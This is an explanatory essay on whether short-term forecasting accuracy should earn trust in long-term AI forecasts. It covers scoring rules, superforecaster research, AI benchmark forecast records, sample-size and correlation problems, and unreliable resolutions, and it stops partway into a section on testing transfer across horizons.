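# The Faustian bargain strategy: trusting long-term forecasts because of short-term accuracy

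## What the strategy is and what it assumes

The Faustian bargain strategy is to give more weight to long-term forecasts from people who are more accurate on short-term questions. For artificial intelligence (AI), that might mean scoring people's forecasts of how well AI systems will do on standard tests next year, then giving more weight to the best scorers' forecasts of when AI will match human abilities or whether it will cause a catastrophe. A question resolves when people learn its outcome and can score the forecasts on it. The horizon is the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome, which is months for next year's test results and decades for the arrival of human-level AI.

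Suppose that two forecasters, Ana and Ben, disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Ana says 12% and Ben says 2%. They are fictional, but their estimates come from a tournament that researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, gave 12% as the estimate of subject specialists and 2% as that of generalists with good forecasting records. Nobody can score either forecast today, but Ben did better than Ana on last year's AI questions. Should that settle whose forecast for 2100 to believe?

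Discussion probably won't settle the disagreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of debate in the same tournament, with incentives to share the best arguments, moved neither side materially. Even someone who could wait until 2100 would learn surprisingly little. If the year passes without a catastrophe, Ben will have given that outcome 98% and Ana 88%, and a ratio of 1.1 to 1 is very weak evidence that Ben understood the matter better. Meanwhile, people need forecasts to work with. Rodriguez mentions that the researcher Matt Clancy's results on whether the returns to science are good changed a great deal depending on which group's forecasts he used.

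Relying on Ben's record gives the user a public, measurable reason to trust him. Anyone, including Ana or an official who knows nothing about AI, can recompute his score from dated forecasts and known outcomes. In exchange, the user gives up assurance that the score measures the right skill. Ben has shown that he can predict a year of AI news, but his record doesn't directly test whether he can predict what AI will do to the world over most of a century. The name fits because Faust, in the legend, gets knowledge from the devil at once and gives up his soul later. The user gets a measurement at once and may find out decades later, or never, that it measured the wrong thing.

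### Scoring a forecast

A probability forecast assigns a number, such as 70%, to a precisely worded event. The usual score for such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and a lower score is better. Here is how Ben might have beaten Ana on three questions.

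| Question about last year | Outcome | Ana | Squared gap | Ben | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would an AI system pass a certain exam? | 1 | 60% | 0.16 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Would a certain company release a new model? | 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Would a certain AI law pass? | 0 | 30% | 0.09 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Brier score | | | 0.17 | | 0.05 |

Someone who answered 50% every time would get a Brier score of 0.25. Some authors use a version that adds the squared gap for "no" to the squared gap for "yes", which doubles the score. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), for instance, puts pure chance at 0.5.

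The squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose that Ana really believes an event has probability *q* but reports *p*. The score she should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on what she reports, so she does best by reporting *p* = *q*, which makes the first term zero. Exaggerating in either direction worsens her score on average.

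Calibration is a narrower notion than accuracy. A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be useless. If half of all questions resolve yes, someone who always says 50% has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.25. To score better, a forecaster must also tell likely events from unlikely ones. The social scientist Philip Tetlock told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, that the best forecasters in his research could distinguish 10 to 15 degrees of uncertainty on geopolitical questions, whereas most people struggle to make finer distinctions than yes, no and maybe.

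### Where superforecasters came from

Tetlock became interested in scoring forecasts because of a debate about the Soviet Union. In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* he recalled that in 1984 American liberals feared Reagan would escalate the conflict towards nuclear war, while conservatives thought the Soviet system would not change. Neither side foresaw Gorbachev's reforms, but afterwards both explained them fluently, and nearly everyone felt they had been right in some way. Tetlock started collecting forecasts from specialists to compare them with what happened, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. The specialists were overconfident. When they were 85% sure of something, it happened roughly 65% to 70% of the time. On some kinds of question they struggled to beat a simple extrapolation of past trends. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had told Tetlock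 early on that the average expert would struggle to outperform an attentive reader of the *New York Times*, and Tetlock regards that as a more or less accurate summary of the data.

American intelligence officials responded by funding research on how to do better. Their research agency, IARPA, sponsored a forecasting tournament, in which participants give probabilities on a common set of questions and the organisers score them. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won it. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) asked which inferences such a victory does and does not support. The team recruited members of the public through a website, trained them in probabilistic reasoning, put some of them into groups and combined their answers statistically. The term "superforecaster" comes from this work and refers to a generalist whom researchers selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments.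 A domain expert, by contrast, is someone who knows a subject well, with or without a forecasting record.

IARPA's questions included whether Greece would leave the eurozone and what Russia would do in Crimea. Tetlock told EA Global that the longest questions had horizons of 18 to 24 months and that most ran for 12 months or less. Within that range, an average that gives more weight to the forecasters with the best records and to the most recent forecasts is more accurate than a plain average.

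The Faustian bargain strategy extends this technique from a year to several decades. The forum essay *Early-warning Forecasting Center* describes the same extension across the field as a whole, where most forecasting work covers horizons from a week to about three years, but most of the argument for its value relies on horizons beyond ten years.

Several writers recommend or use the strategy without using this name. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, another forum post, states it most plainly, listing among its tools for long-term forecasting the assumption that people with good short-term calibration will also do well in the long term. The post says some reliance on this is probably unavoidable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, giving more weight to the forecasters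 who do best, but it treats the extension to long horizons as an open problem.

Clancy went further and let the idea influence which estimates he used. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), he judged the superforecasters' estimates of biological catastrophe more likely to be true than the experts'. Track records were one of his three reasons, though he called the evidence for them scant. For example, superforecasters had done better than academics at estimating ranges for the effects of development programmes several years ahead, which he admitted is "a far cry from forecasting biocatastrophes over the next century". His other reasons were signs of a pessimistic bias among people with high estimates, and the finding that people with low estimates were better at predicting what other forecasters would say.

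### Five assumptions

Getting from Ben's score to belief in his 2% takes five steps, and any of them can fail.

First, the strategy assumes that measured accuracy reflects skill. On three questions, it may well reflect luck. If the AI law in the table had passed, the same forecasts would have given Ana a score of 0.30 and Ben 0.31, making Ana the slightly better forecaster. Luck would matter less over hundreds of questions. Statisticians define reliability as the share of the variation in measured accuracy that comes from stable skill rather than luck. A record with low reliability supports no conclusion about any forecaster at any horizon.

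The skill must also persist. Forecasters who topped last year's table by luck will drift back towards the average this year. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours that this mostly does not happen to the best forecasters, who stay fairly well calibrated over time and "don't regress too much toward the mean". That is good evidence for the kind of question he studied, but it covers persistence only over the life of a research programme, and Ben's 2% requires more than that.

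The strategy depends on transfer, the degree to which forecasters who are more accurate at short horizons are also more accurate at long ones. Transfer is hard to check against old long-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found it difficult to learn much from them, partly because they were often too vague to judge. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock want to find forecasters who get early indicators right and rely on those forecasters to see further ahead, but they concede that "no one yet knows how fast predictive links will fade". In his introduction to Tetlock's *How to Win at Forecasting*, Kahneman took Tetlock's 2005 book to have shown that accurate long-term political forecasting is, to a good approximation, impossible. If nobody has any skill at long horizons, Ben's skill cannot transfer, and his record gives no reason to prefer his number to Ana's.

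Even if forecasting skill survives the longer horizon, it still has to carry over to a different kind of question. World population in 2100 is far off, but it is a familiar quantity with a long history of data, whereas an AI catastrophe has never happened, and both Ana and Ben consider one unlikely. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that exceptional forecasting ability in one domain need not transfer to another. Accuracy on rare events is also hard to measure. Karger explained to Rodriguez and Harris that if researchers ask about many events that each have a tiny chance of happening, most likely none of them will happen, and nobody will learn whether 1% or one in a million was nearer the truth. As a result, there is very little research on whether anyone forecasts such events accurately. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool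 for making sense of AI progress*, calls superforecasters an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

The remaining assumption is that the record distinguishes between the people who disagree. If Ana and Ben had given nearly the same answers to last year's questions, their scores would be nearly the same however long the list, and the gap between 12% and 2% would remain.

Karger compared the third of his participants who were most worried about AI with the third who were least worried, and found few short-run questions on which the two groups' typical answers differed much. He likened this to a flat curve and an exponential one, which look alike near their starting point. He called it "completely wishful thinking" to suppose that two years of results would show who was right about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute's later paper, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential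 Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well on average on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Ben's clear lead over Ana in the example is therefore a favourable case for the strategy, and perhaps an unusual one.

Someone can find each of the five assumptions plausible and still be right to doubt the conclusion, because it depends on all of them. If each had an 80% chance of holding given that the ones before it held, the chance of all five holding would be about 33%. This figure is only an illustration, and most of the assumptions hold to some degree rather than being either true or false.

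### The case for the strategy

None of this makes the strategy bad, because the user has to compare it with other ways of choosing whom to believe. A perfect guide would be a long track record on century-scale questions about new technologies, but no living person has one. People mostly go by credentials, confidence and eloquence. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock joke that a common version in offices is to follow the highest-paid person in the room.

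Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, since the experts described above were wrong about a third of the time when they were 85% sure. Eloquence may be a worse guide, because the commentators of the 1980s could all explain the Soviet collapse well after it had happened, and their explanations would not have shown a listener which of them could forecast. Public debate also rewards exaggeration. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours that exaggerating is the right approach for someone who wants political influence or media exposure, but that someone who does it in a forecasting tournament will "get creamed". A short-term record at least comes from a setting where people do worse if they overstate their case.

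The strategy does not require short-term accuracy to predict long-term accuracy strongly. If the correlation between them is modest but positive, and eloquence has no correlation with long-term accuracy, then leaning towards Ben is still the better policy, although it will often turn out wrong. With only a modest correlation, though, the user should lean towards him only modestly.

The habits of good forecasters also look general, which is some reason to expect a positive correlation. The Long Now Foundation's (2015) summary of a talk by Tetlock describes how they approached the question of whether Bashar al-Assad would lose power in Syria. They began with the base rate, meaning how often events of that kind happen. Assad was a dictator, and most dictators stay in office for a very long time. They considered the latest news only after that, and tried neither to overreact to it nor to dismiss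 it. Tetlock also found that the best forecasters scored well on tests of abstract reasoning and treated their beliefs as hypotheses to test. None of this is specific to Syria or to a one-year horizon. Someone could apply the same method to Ana and Ben's question by asking how often past technologies have killed a tenth of humanity, and then how AI differs from them.

General habits of judgement can work even on questions that look unprecedented. Tetlock showed this by checking forecasts of hundreds of events in world politics, a field where a common objection was that every event is unique and so probabilities mean nothing. The best forecasters turned out to be well calibrated. This is weaker support for trusting forecasts about 2100 than it may seem, because those events all resolved soon and the forecasters could revise their numbers as news came in. *Long‐range subjective‐probability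 forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) gives a more direct hint. It found that accuracy fell faster with time on topics where expertise had given no edge in shorter-range forecasts. The study compared topics rather than individual forecasters, so it does not establish that short-range skill transfers to long-range forecasts, but this is the sort of pattern one would hope to see if the two skills had something in common.

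Credentials are the strongest alternative to a track record as a reason to trust a forecaster, because they are evidence of knowledge, and the question may require knowledge of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, acknowledges that its participants have no known special skill at forecasting, but still counts them among the people best placed to make informed guesses, because they know the technology and have watched it develop. Karger similarly told Rodriguez and Harris that superforecasters earned their records in fairly regular times, on regular geopolitical questions, and that if AI is changing the world fast enough, people at the frontier of the technology may see things that a careful generalist misses. Whether to go with Ben therefore depends partly on what kind of question the long-term one is. His habits should serve him well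 if it resembles other questions about slow institutions and new inventions, but if the answer depends on technical facts about systems that do not yet exist, Ana may have the better claim, provided that her 12% actually comes from such knowledge.

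## Building a short-term record that measures skill

Three questions were enough to illustrate the Brier score, but they are far too few to show whether Ben forecasts better than Ana. To find out, someone has to choose more questions, a scoring rule and some simple baselines, and decide how many outcomes to wait for. A poor choice on any of these can result in ranking people by diligence, enthusiasm for AI or luck rather than skill.

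### Choosing the questions

A useful short-term question is close in subject to the long-term question and has an outcome that nobody will dispute. Forecasters also have to disagree about the answer, a requirement that is easy to neglect. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's forecasts of a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that the best AI system can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For the end of 2026, the median specialist forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. These forecasts are so close that the outcome will hardly show which group's typical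 forecast is better, although it may show which individuals within each group forecast better.

The panel disagreed more about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 33% of them by the end of 2030, while a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%. The institute hopes to find the most accurate forecasters on questions like this and see "what they believe about other topics", which is the first half of the Faustian bargain strategy.

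Organisers are tempted to ask whatever is easiest to score. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, examined the questions in ForecastBench, which compares the forecasting of AI systems and people. Of 6,402 questions, 3,220 came from a database of armed conflicts and followed a few fixed templates, and only 259 were about science and technology. Betting sites are skewed too. Polymarket has many questions on sport and cryptocurrency prices, and Manifold has many personal ones, such as whether the person asking will go to the gym today. The paper is about AI forecasters, but the same problem applies to people. Ben could build an excellent record on such questions without ever forecasting anything about AI.

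A tournament designed as a whole can cover a wider range of subjects. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes one on the forecasting platform Metaculus, with 297 questions on topics from AI and elections to nuclear risk. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them.

Scoring only the questions that have already resolved also biases the record. Suppose that Ana and Ben answer a hundred questions of the form "Will this happen by 2030?" and the user scores them in 2027. Every question with a known outcome will have resolved yes, so whoever gave higher probabilities to every question will score better. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in existing collections of questions, one of which included whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. They recommend using only questions for which the scorer could have confirmed any possible answer by the time of scoring.

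AI questions are especially prone to this because many ask for the best result by a certain date. That result can only rise, so checking early can show that people expected too little progress but not that they expected too much. On 8 May 2026, METR reported a task length of 3 hours and 6 minutes, already close to what the panel expected for the end of December.

### Scoring and adjusting for difficulty

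Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting what they believe, but some questions affect the score much more than others. If an event has probability *b*, someone who always reports *b* should expect a score of *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 for an even chance but only 0.0475 for a 5% chance, so there is little to gain on rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions of each kind. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but reports 50% on every even-chance question scores 0.125. One who reports 5% on every rare event but averages 0.15 on the other questions scores about 0.10, and looks better. Since Ana and Ben disagree about an event that both consider unlikely, the ordinary Brier table could rank the wrong forecaster higher.

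The logarithmic score is more sensitive here. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. If an event happens to which Ana gave 12% and Ben 2%, their squared gaps are close, at 0.77 and 0.96, but their logarithmic scores are further apart, at −2.1 and −3.9. However, giving 0% to a single event that then happens permanently ruins a forecaster's record.

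Calibration is a poor substitute for either score. In another of Paleka and colleagues' examples, 100 cardinals enter a conclave and one becomes pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. She looks miscalibrated because one in five of her 10% forecasts came true, but her forecasts are far more informative, and her Brier score is correspondingly better, at 0.0085 against 0.0099. Paleka and colleagues suggest reporting the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration together.

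Many AI questions ask for a quantity rather than a yes or no. For these, organisers can ask each person for the values that the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, give a standard rule for scoring these values. If the outcome *x* lies above the stated value *q* for level *α*, the penalty is *α*(*x* − *q*). If it lies below, the penalty is (1 − *α*)(*q* − *x*). For the 25% value, overshooting is penalised three times as much per unit as undershooting, so people do best on average by giving the value they really think has a 25% chance of being too high. Penalties in dollars and in percentage points can't be averaged together, so the researchers ranked people within each question and averaged the ranks.

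Raw scores are also unfair if Ana answers harder questions than Ben. The simplest solution is to have everyone answer every question. Where that is impractical, Karvetski and colleagues adjust the scores in two ways, which they apply to the IARPA tournament that Tetlock's team won. The first compares each forecast with the median of the previous 11 forecasts that other people made on the same question. Only 43% of forecasts beat that median, and 48% did worse. The second takes the average score on a question, subtracts the forecaster's own score and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. If the average on a hard question is 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.08, Ana's 0.16 earns her +0.5. If the average on an easy question is 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.02, Ben's 0.03 also earns him +0.5.

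In the researchers' version of the second adjustment, they scored each person's current forecast on every day that a question was open, so people who kept revising as news arrived did better. That is a skill, but someone using a forecast for 2100 today has to act before most of the news arrives. For this purpose, it seems better to keep a separate score for first forecasts.

### Beating simple baselines

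Comparing forecasters with each other can't show whether any of them has skill, since someone will rank first even if everyone is guessing. The user also needs to know what a simple rule would have scored, such as predicting no change or extending the recent trend.

A survey of forecasts for 2025 shows how much the comparison can matter. AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, collected forecasts from 421 people, mostly through social media and its newsletter, and analysed the results with Epoch AI, a research organisation. Most respondents who had worked on AI had five years' experience or less. Half of all respondents expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The first five rows below are benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI systems.

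| Question for the end of 2025 | Earlier value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
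| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

On most of the benchmarks, the median forecast was far more accurate than predicting no change. On SWE-bench Verified it was only slightly better, with an error of 7 percentage points compared with 9 for predicting no change. On public concern about technology, predicting no change was much more accurate, with an error below 0.2 points compared with about 1.4 for the forecasters.

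Trend extrapolation would not have made the revenue forecast accurate. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. The survey gave them a starting point of $4.7 billion, which was out of date because it relied on a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of that year, but tripling even that gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew about 4.8 times. People can also extrapolate the same trend in different ways. Respondents who said they were extrapolating RE-Bench scores arrived at different numbers, so the user should write down the formula and the starting data before seeing any outcomes.

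Respondents to the survey also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in several areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. Those forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time.

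Other groups have mostly expected too little progress. At the end of 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted that the best AI system in 2026 would score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard). Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level the median expert had expected for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes two earlier contests that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised in 2021 and 2022. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores in both.

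*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. In March 2025, Todd had published his own figures for where the trend would lead by the end of 2026 if it continued, and these were also too low. Lifland and Kokotajlo's scenario of very fast progress erred in the other direction. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at roughly 65% of the pace they predicted, an estimate they later revised to about 75%.

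These results are some reason to expect a typical panel's next forecast to be too low as well. They are much weaker evidence about which individuals are skilled, because a person who always expects fast progress will do well in a fast year even if she has no insight into it.

### How many questions are enough

Suppose that Ben really is better than Ana, by 0.02 on the Brier score in the long run. On any single question the difference between their scores will be mostly noise. Assume that these differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. The average difference over *n* independent questions then has a standard error, or typical size of error, of 0.15/√*n*. A common convention is to take a gap seriously once it reaches two standard errors, which requires

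0.02 = 2 × 0.15/√*n*, so √*n* = 15 and *n* = 225.

If the true gap were 0.01, the user would need 900 questions. The figure of 225 is a minimum, because the measured gap will fall short of the true one about half the time. For an 80% chance of seeing a gap of two standard errors, the user needs about 450 questions rather than 225.

With fewer questions, the less skilled forecaster often scores better. On the same assumptions, Ana would beat Ben about a third of the time over ten questions and about 9% of the time over 99, the number that Metaculus's professionals answered. The Forecasting Research Institute used 38 questions to compare superforecasters with domain experts in its 2022 tournament.

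All this assumes the questions are independent, but AI questions usually aren't. When OpenAI's o3 appeared around the time of the AI Digest survey, the highest known score rose from 2% to 24% on FrontierMath and from 55% to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Anyone who had underestimated o3 was wrong on both benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that scores on all five of the survey's benchmarks tend to move together, perhaps because they reflect one underlying level of capability. Revenue and public concern may also depend partly on the same surprises in capability.

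If questions come in groups of *m*, with a correlation of *ρ* between the score differences within a group, the required number of questions grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8 and the requirement rises from 225 to 630. Under the same assumptions, 99 questions provide only about as much information as 35 independent ones, and the chance that Ana wrongly comes out ahead rises from 9% to about 21%.

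Adding more questions to the same groups soon stops helping, because *k* groups are never worth more than *k*/*ρ* independent questions. Five groups with a correlation of 0.2 are worth at most 25, even if they contain a thousand questions. Reaching 225 would take more than 45 groups, or more than 45 years if all the AI questions in a given year formed a single group. It should take less time than that, since laws, chip exports and benchmark scores don't all move together, but a dozen new benchmarks for the same models will add much less than they appear to. The user can get more independent groups by including questions about elections, epidemics and commodity prices, though these would test Ben on subjects further from the one that matters.

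Real tournaments show uncertainty on this scale. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists four quarterly comparisons between Metaculus's professionals and AI forecasting programs. The programs were behind every time, by 8.9 to 20 points on the platform's scale, but each 95% confidence interval was 17 to 21 points wide, and in one quarter it included zero. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise warns in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that its results depend on which questions have resolved so far and may shift as more do.

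The same problem affects the AI Digest survey's most relevant finding for this strategy. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than the others, but the two groups scored about equally. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The survey had many respondents, but they all answered the same handful of correlated questions and the same surprises affected them all, so it could easily have missed a real difference in skill. Still, the 2025 scores give a user no good reason to prefer either group's timelines.

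### How stable skill is

If luck dominated forecasting records, last year's scores would not predict this year's. Karvetski and colleagues tested this over the four seasons of the IARPA tournament, from 2011 to 2015. They correlated accuracy in successive seasons for people who had at least five scored questions in the first season and had explained their forecasts on at least five in the second. A correlation of 1 would mean that one season's scores predicted the next season's perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were no help. The correlations for the three pairs of seasons were 0.72, 0.68 and 0.71, averaging 0.70.

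A correlation of about 0.7 between seasons is high for human judgement. If two seasons measure the same skill equally well, the correlation between them estimates the reliability of the scores, so about 70% of the variation in a season's scores would reflect something stable. A forecaster who finished one standard deviation above average in one season would typically finish about 0.7 standard deviations above average in the next.

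However, part of what stayed stable was how many questions people answered. To avoid extreme scores for people who answered only a few, Karvetski and colleagues multiplied each person's adjusted accuracy by the share of the season's questions they answered. If two people are equally accurate, at +0.3, but one answers 80% of the questions and the other 10%, they score 0.24 and 0.03. If each stays as active the next year, the gap will persist even though neither is the better forecaster. The correlation for accuracy alone might therefore be lower than 0.70. The result covers only people who stayed for at least two seasons, and geopolitical questions that were open for weeks or months. At those horizons, it is good evidence that skill persists from one year to the next.

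A person's accuracy in the previous season had a correlation of only 0.13 with how well a single one of their forecasts did against the median of recent forecasts. This is compatible with the 0.70, because the score on a single forecast depends mostly on chance. Even when a 10% forecast is exactly right, the event happens one time in ten, and the forecaster then gets a terrible score. Averaging over many questions removes much of that noise, but the user's long-term question is also a single forecast. Even at a horizon of months, a good record is only weak evidence that any particular answer will turn out well.

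Written reasons can add some information when the record is short. The same researchers had an AI model rate each explanation for 60 features, such as whether the writer consulted past frequencies or oversimplified the problem, and combined the ratings into one score. For single forecasts, that score had a correlation of 0.16 with accuracy, slightly higher than past accuracy did. For forecasters over a whole season, past accuracy had the higher correlation, at 0.70 compared with 0.55 for explanations. The method was better for identifying poor forecasters than the best ones, so the user might learn from it that Ben reasons carelessly, but probably not which of two careful people forecasts better.

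Human readers are less dependable judges of explanations. In the tournament, their ratings correlated at only 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, and they strongly favoured longer explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. In a later study, the correlation for human ratings was 0.19, slightly higher than the AI model's 0.16.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong or unclear

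A forecasting score is only as reliable as the outcomes it is based on, and benchmark results are often less reliable than they look. A reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that the 33% that made LEAP's experts seem so far off came from a set of only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and the median expert's forecast of 14% corresponds to about two, so the forecast missed by about three programming problems. The same reader noted that the leading models had already solved three problems between them, though none had solved more than one. Experts probably did underestimate progress, given the results on other benchmarks, but this result is weaker evidence of that than the gap between 14% and 33% suggests.

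The AI Digest survey has several similar cases. The RE-Bench outcome is based on one model's results on five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks newer models might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld outcome as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the median forecaster's error from about 6 points to about 13. In SWE-bench Verified, faulty problems can limit the highest possible score. Epoch AI cites analyses that found errors in 5% to 10% of the problems, but doubts that these errors kept the best result to about 81%, because models have collectively solved 87% of the problems. However, scores above about 95%, which some forecasts predicted, may have been impossible for any model.

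The wording of questions also causes problems. The survey asked for annualised revenue, which is the current rate of sales scaled up to a year. For a fast-growing company, this is much higher than sales over the past twelve months. Of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly had the right quantity in mind, two had the wrong one, and the rest didn't make clear which they meant. Another question asked how dangerous OpenAI considered its models' persuasive abilities, but it never resolved because the company dropped the category.

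It can be hard even to tell what people have forecast. LEAP asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each of three scenarios, slow, moderate or rapid AI progress, in December 2030. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that the answers may not be probabilities. Someone would answer 30% for the slow scenario whether they were 51% or 99% sure that 30% of the panel would choose it. The commenter had earlier complained that the institute's report presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, and the institute agreed to correct that.

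Occasional mistakes in recording outcomes do the most harm to forecasts of rare events. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for one automated method of resolving questions. If 2% of recorded outcomes are wrong, an event that never happens will appear to happen 2% of the time, and a forecaster who knows it is impossible will get the best score by forecasting 2%. Even a very long record with these errors can't distinguish Ben's 2% from one in a million.

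The scorer also needs to choose a scoring method in advance. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, they found that progress had run at 58% to 66% of their scenario's pace. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo explained why they preferred the lower figures, but a scorer who picks the method after seeing the results can make almost any forecaster look somewhat better.

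### Winning by betting on one surprise

Correlated questions allow a forecaster to win without being good. Suppose a tournament has 20 questions about next year, and all of them depend on whether some company makes a breakthrough, which has an even chance of happening. Each question has an 80% chance of resolving yes with a breakthrough and a 20% chance without one. An honest forecaster who knows this reports 50% on every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler assumes the breakthrough will happen and reports 80% on every question. His expected score is 0.16 if it happens and 0.52 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.34. He is the worse forecaster, but if the breakthrough happens, he will very likely beat the honest one. If other gamblers bet on no breakthrough, the winner will usually be a gambler.

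Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he had structured his answers to "maximize my probability of winning" rather than to make each as accurate as he could. Awarding a prize only for first place encourages this strategy, because a contestant who answers honestly and finishes second gets nothing. Paying contestants according to their scores, or hiding the ranking until several rounds are over, should reduce the temptation.

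Better incentives would not help with sincere believers, who may be the larger problem in AI forecasting. Someone convinced that progress is about to accelerate will give the same answers as a gambler betting on fast progress, and someone convinced that it is about to slow will give the same answers as a gambler betting on slow progress. After a year of surprisingly fast progress, many of the top-ranked forecasters will be people who expected acceleration. Their forecasts of human-level AI probably rest on the same conviction, so weighting people by their records will pull the long-term estimate towards early dates. After a disappointing year, it would pull the estimate towards later dates.

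The year provides some evidence for the winners' view. Someone who was certain of the breakthrough gave it twice the probability that the honest forecaster did, so its arrival favours the believer's view by 2 to 1. It is a mistake to count that evidence 20 times because 20 questions depended on the breakthrough.

Rankings from different periods suggest that this is more than a theoretical worry. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, experts underestimated benchmark progress even more than forecasters did in the contests of the early 2020s. In Todd's scorecard for the 18 months to October 2026, experts did better than superforecasters. The people and questions differed, so the reversal may have several causes, but anyone who chose a group based on the first period would have relied on the less accurate one in the second.

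The best protection is to test forecasters over several separate periods. Paleka and colleagues stress that forecasters have to answer the questions at different times, not just answer questions that resolve in different years, so that each unknown, such as who will win an election, affects only one round. The IARPA tournament came close to this by asking new questions each season. One lucky bet could hardly have kept the same people ahead for all four years. AI forecasters have few comparable records so far, and a user who has only one year's results should treat the year's main surprise as roughly one observation.

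## Testing whether short-term accuracy carries over

Suppose several years of results show that Ben is the better forecaster at a horizon of one year. People who want to know whether he will also be better at a horizon of decades often use evidence about something else. They may argue that all forecasts get worse with distance, or that the best forecasters tend not to worry much about AI. Either claim could be true whether or not Ben is still the better forecaster at the longer horizon.

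Transfer depends on who stays ahead, so a direct test needs the same people's scores at both horizons. Suppose Ana's Brier score at one year is 0.20 and Ben's is 0.10, where lower is better. Someone using the strategy would trust Ben's long-term forecasts over Ana's. If Ana and Ben then score 0.28 and 0.18 at 25 years, average accuracy has fallen, but Ben is as far ahead as before and was the right choice. If they score 0.10 and 0.20 instead, average accuracy hasn't changed, but Ben was the wrong choice.

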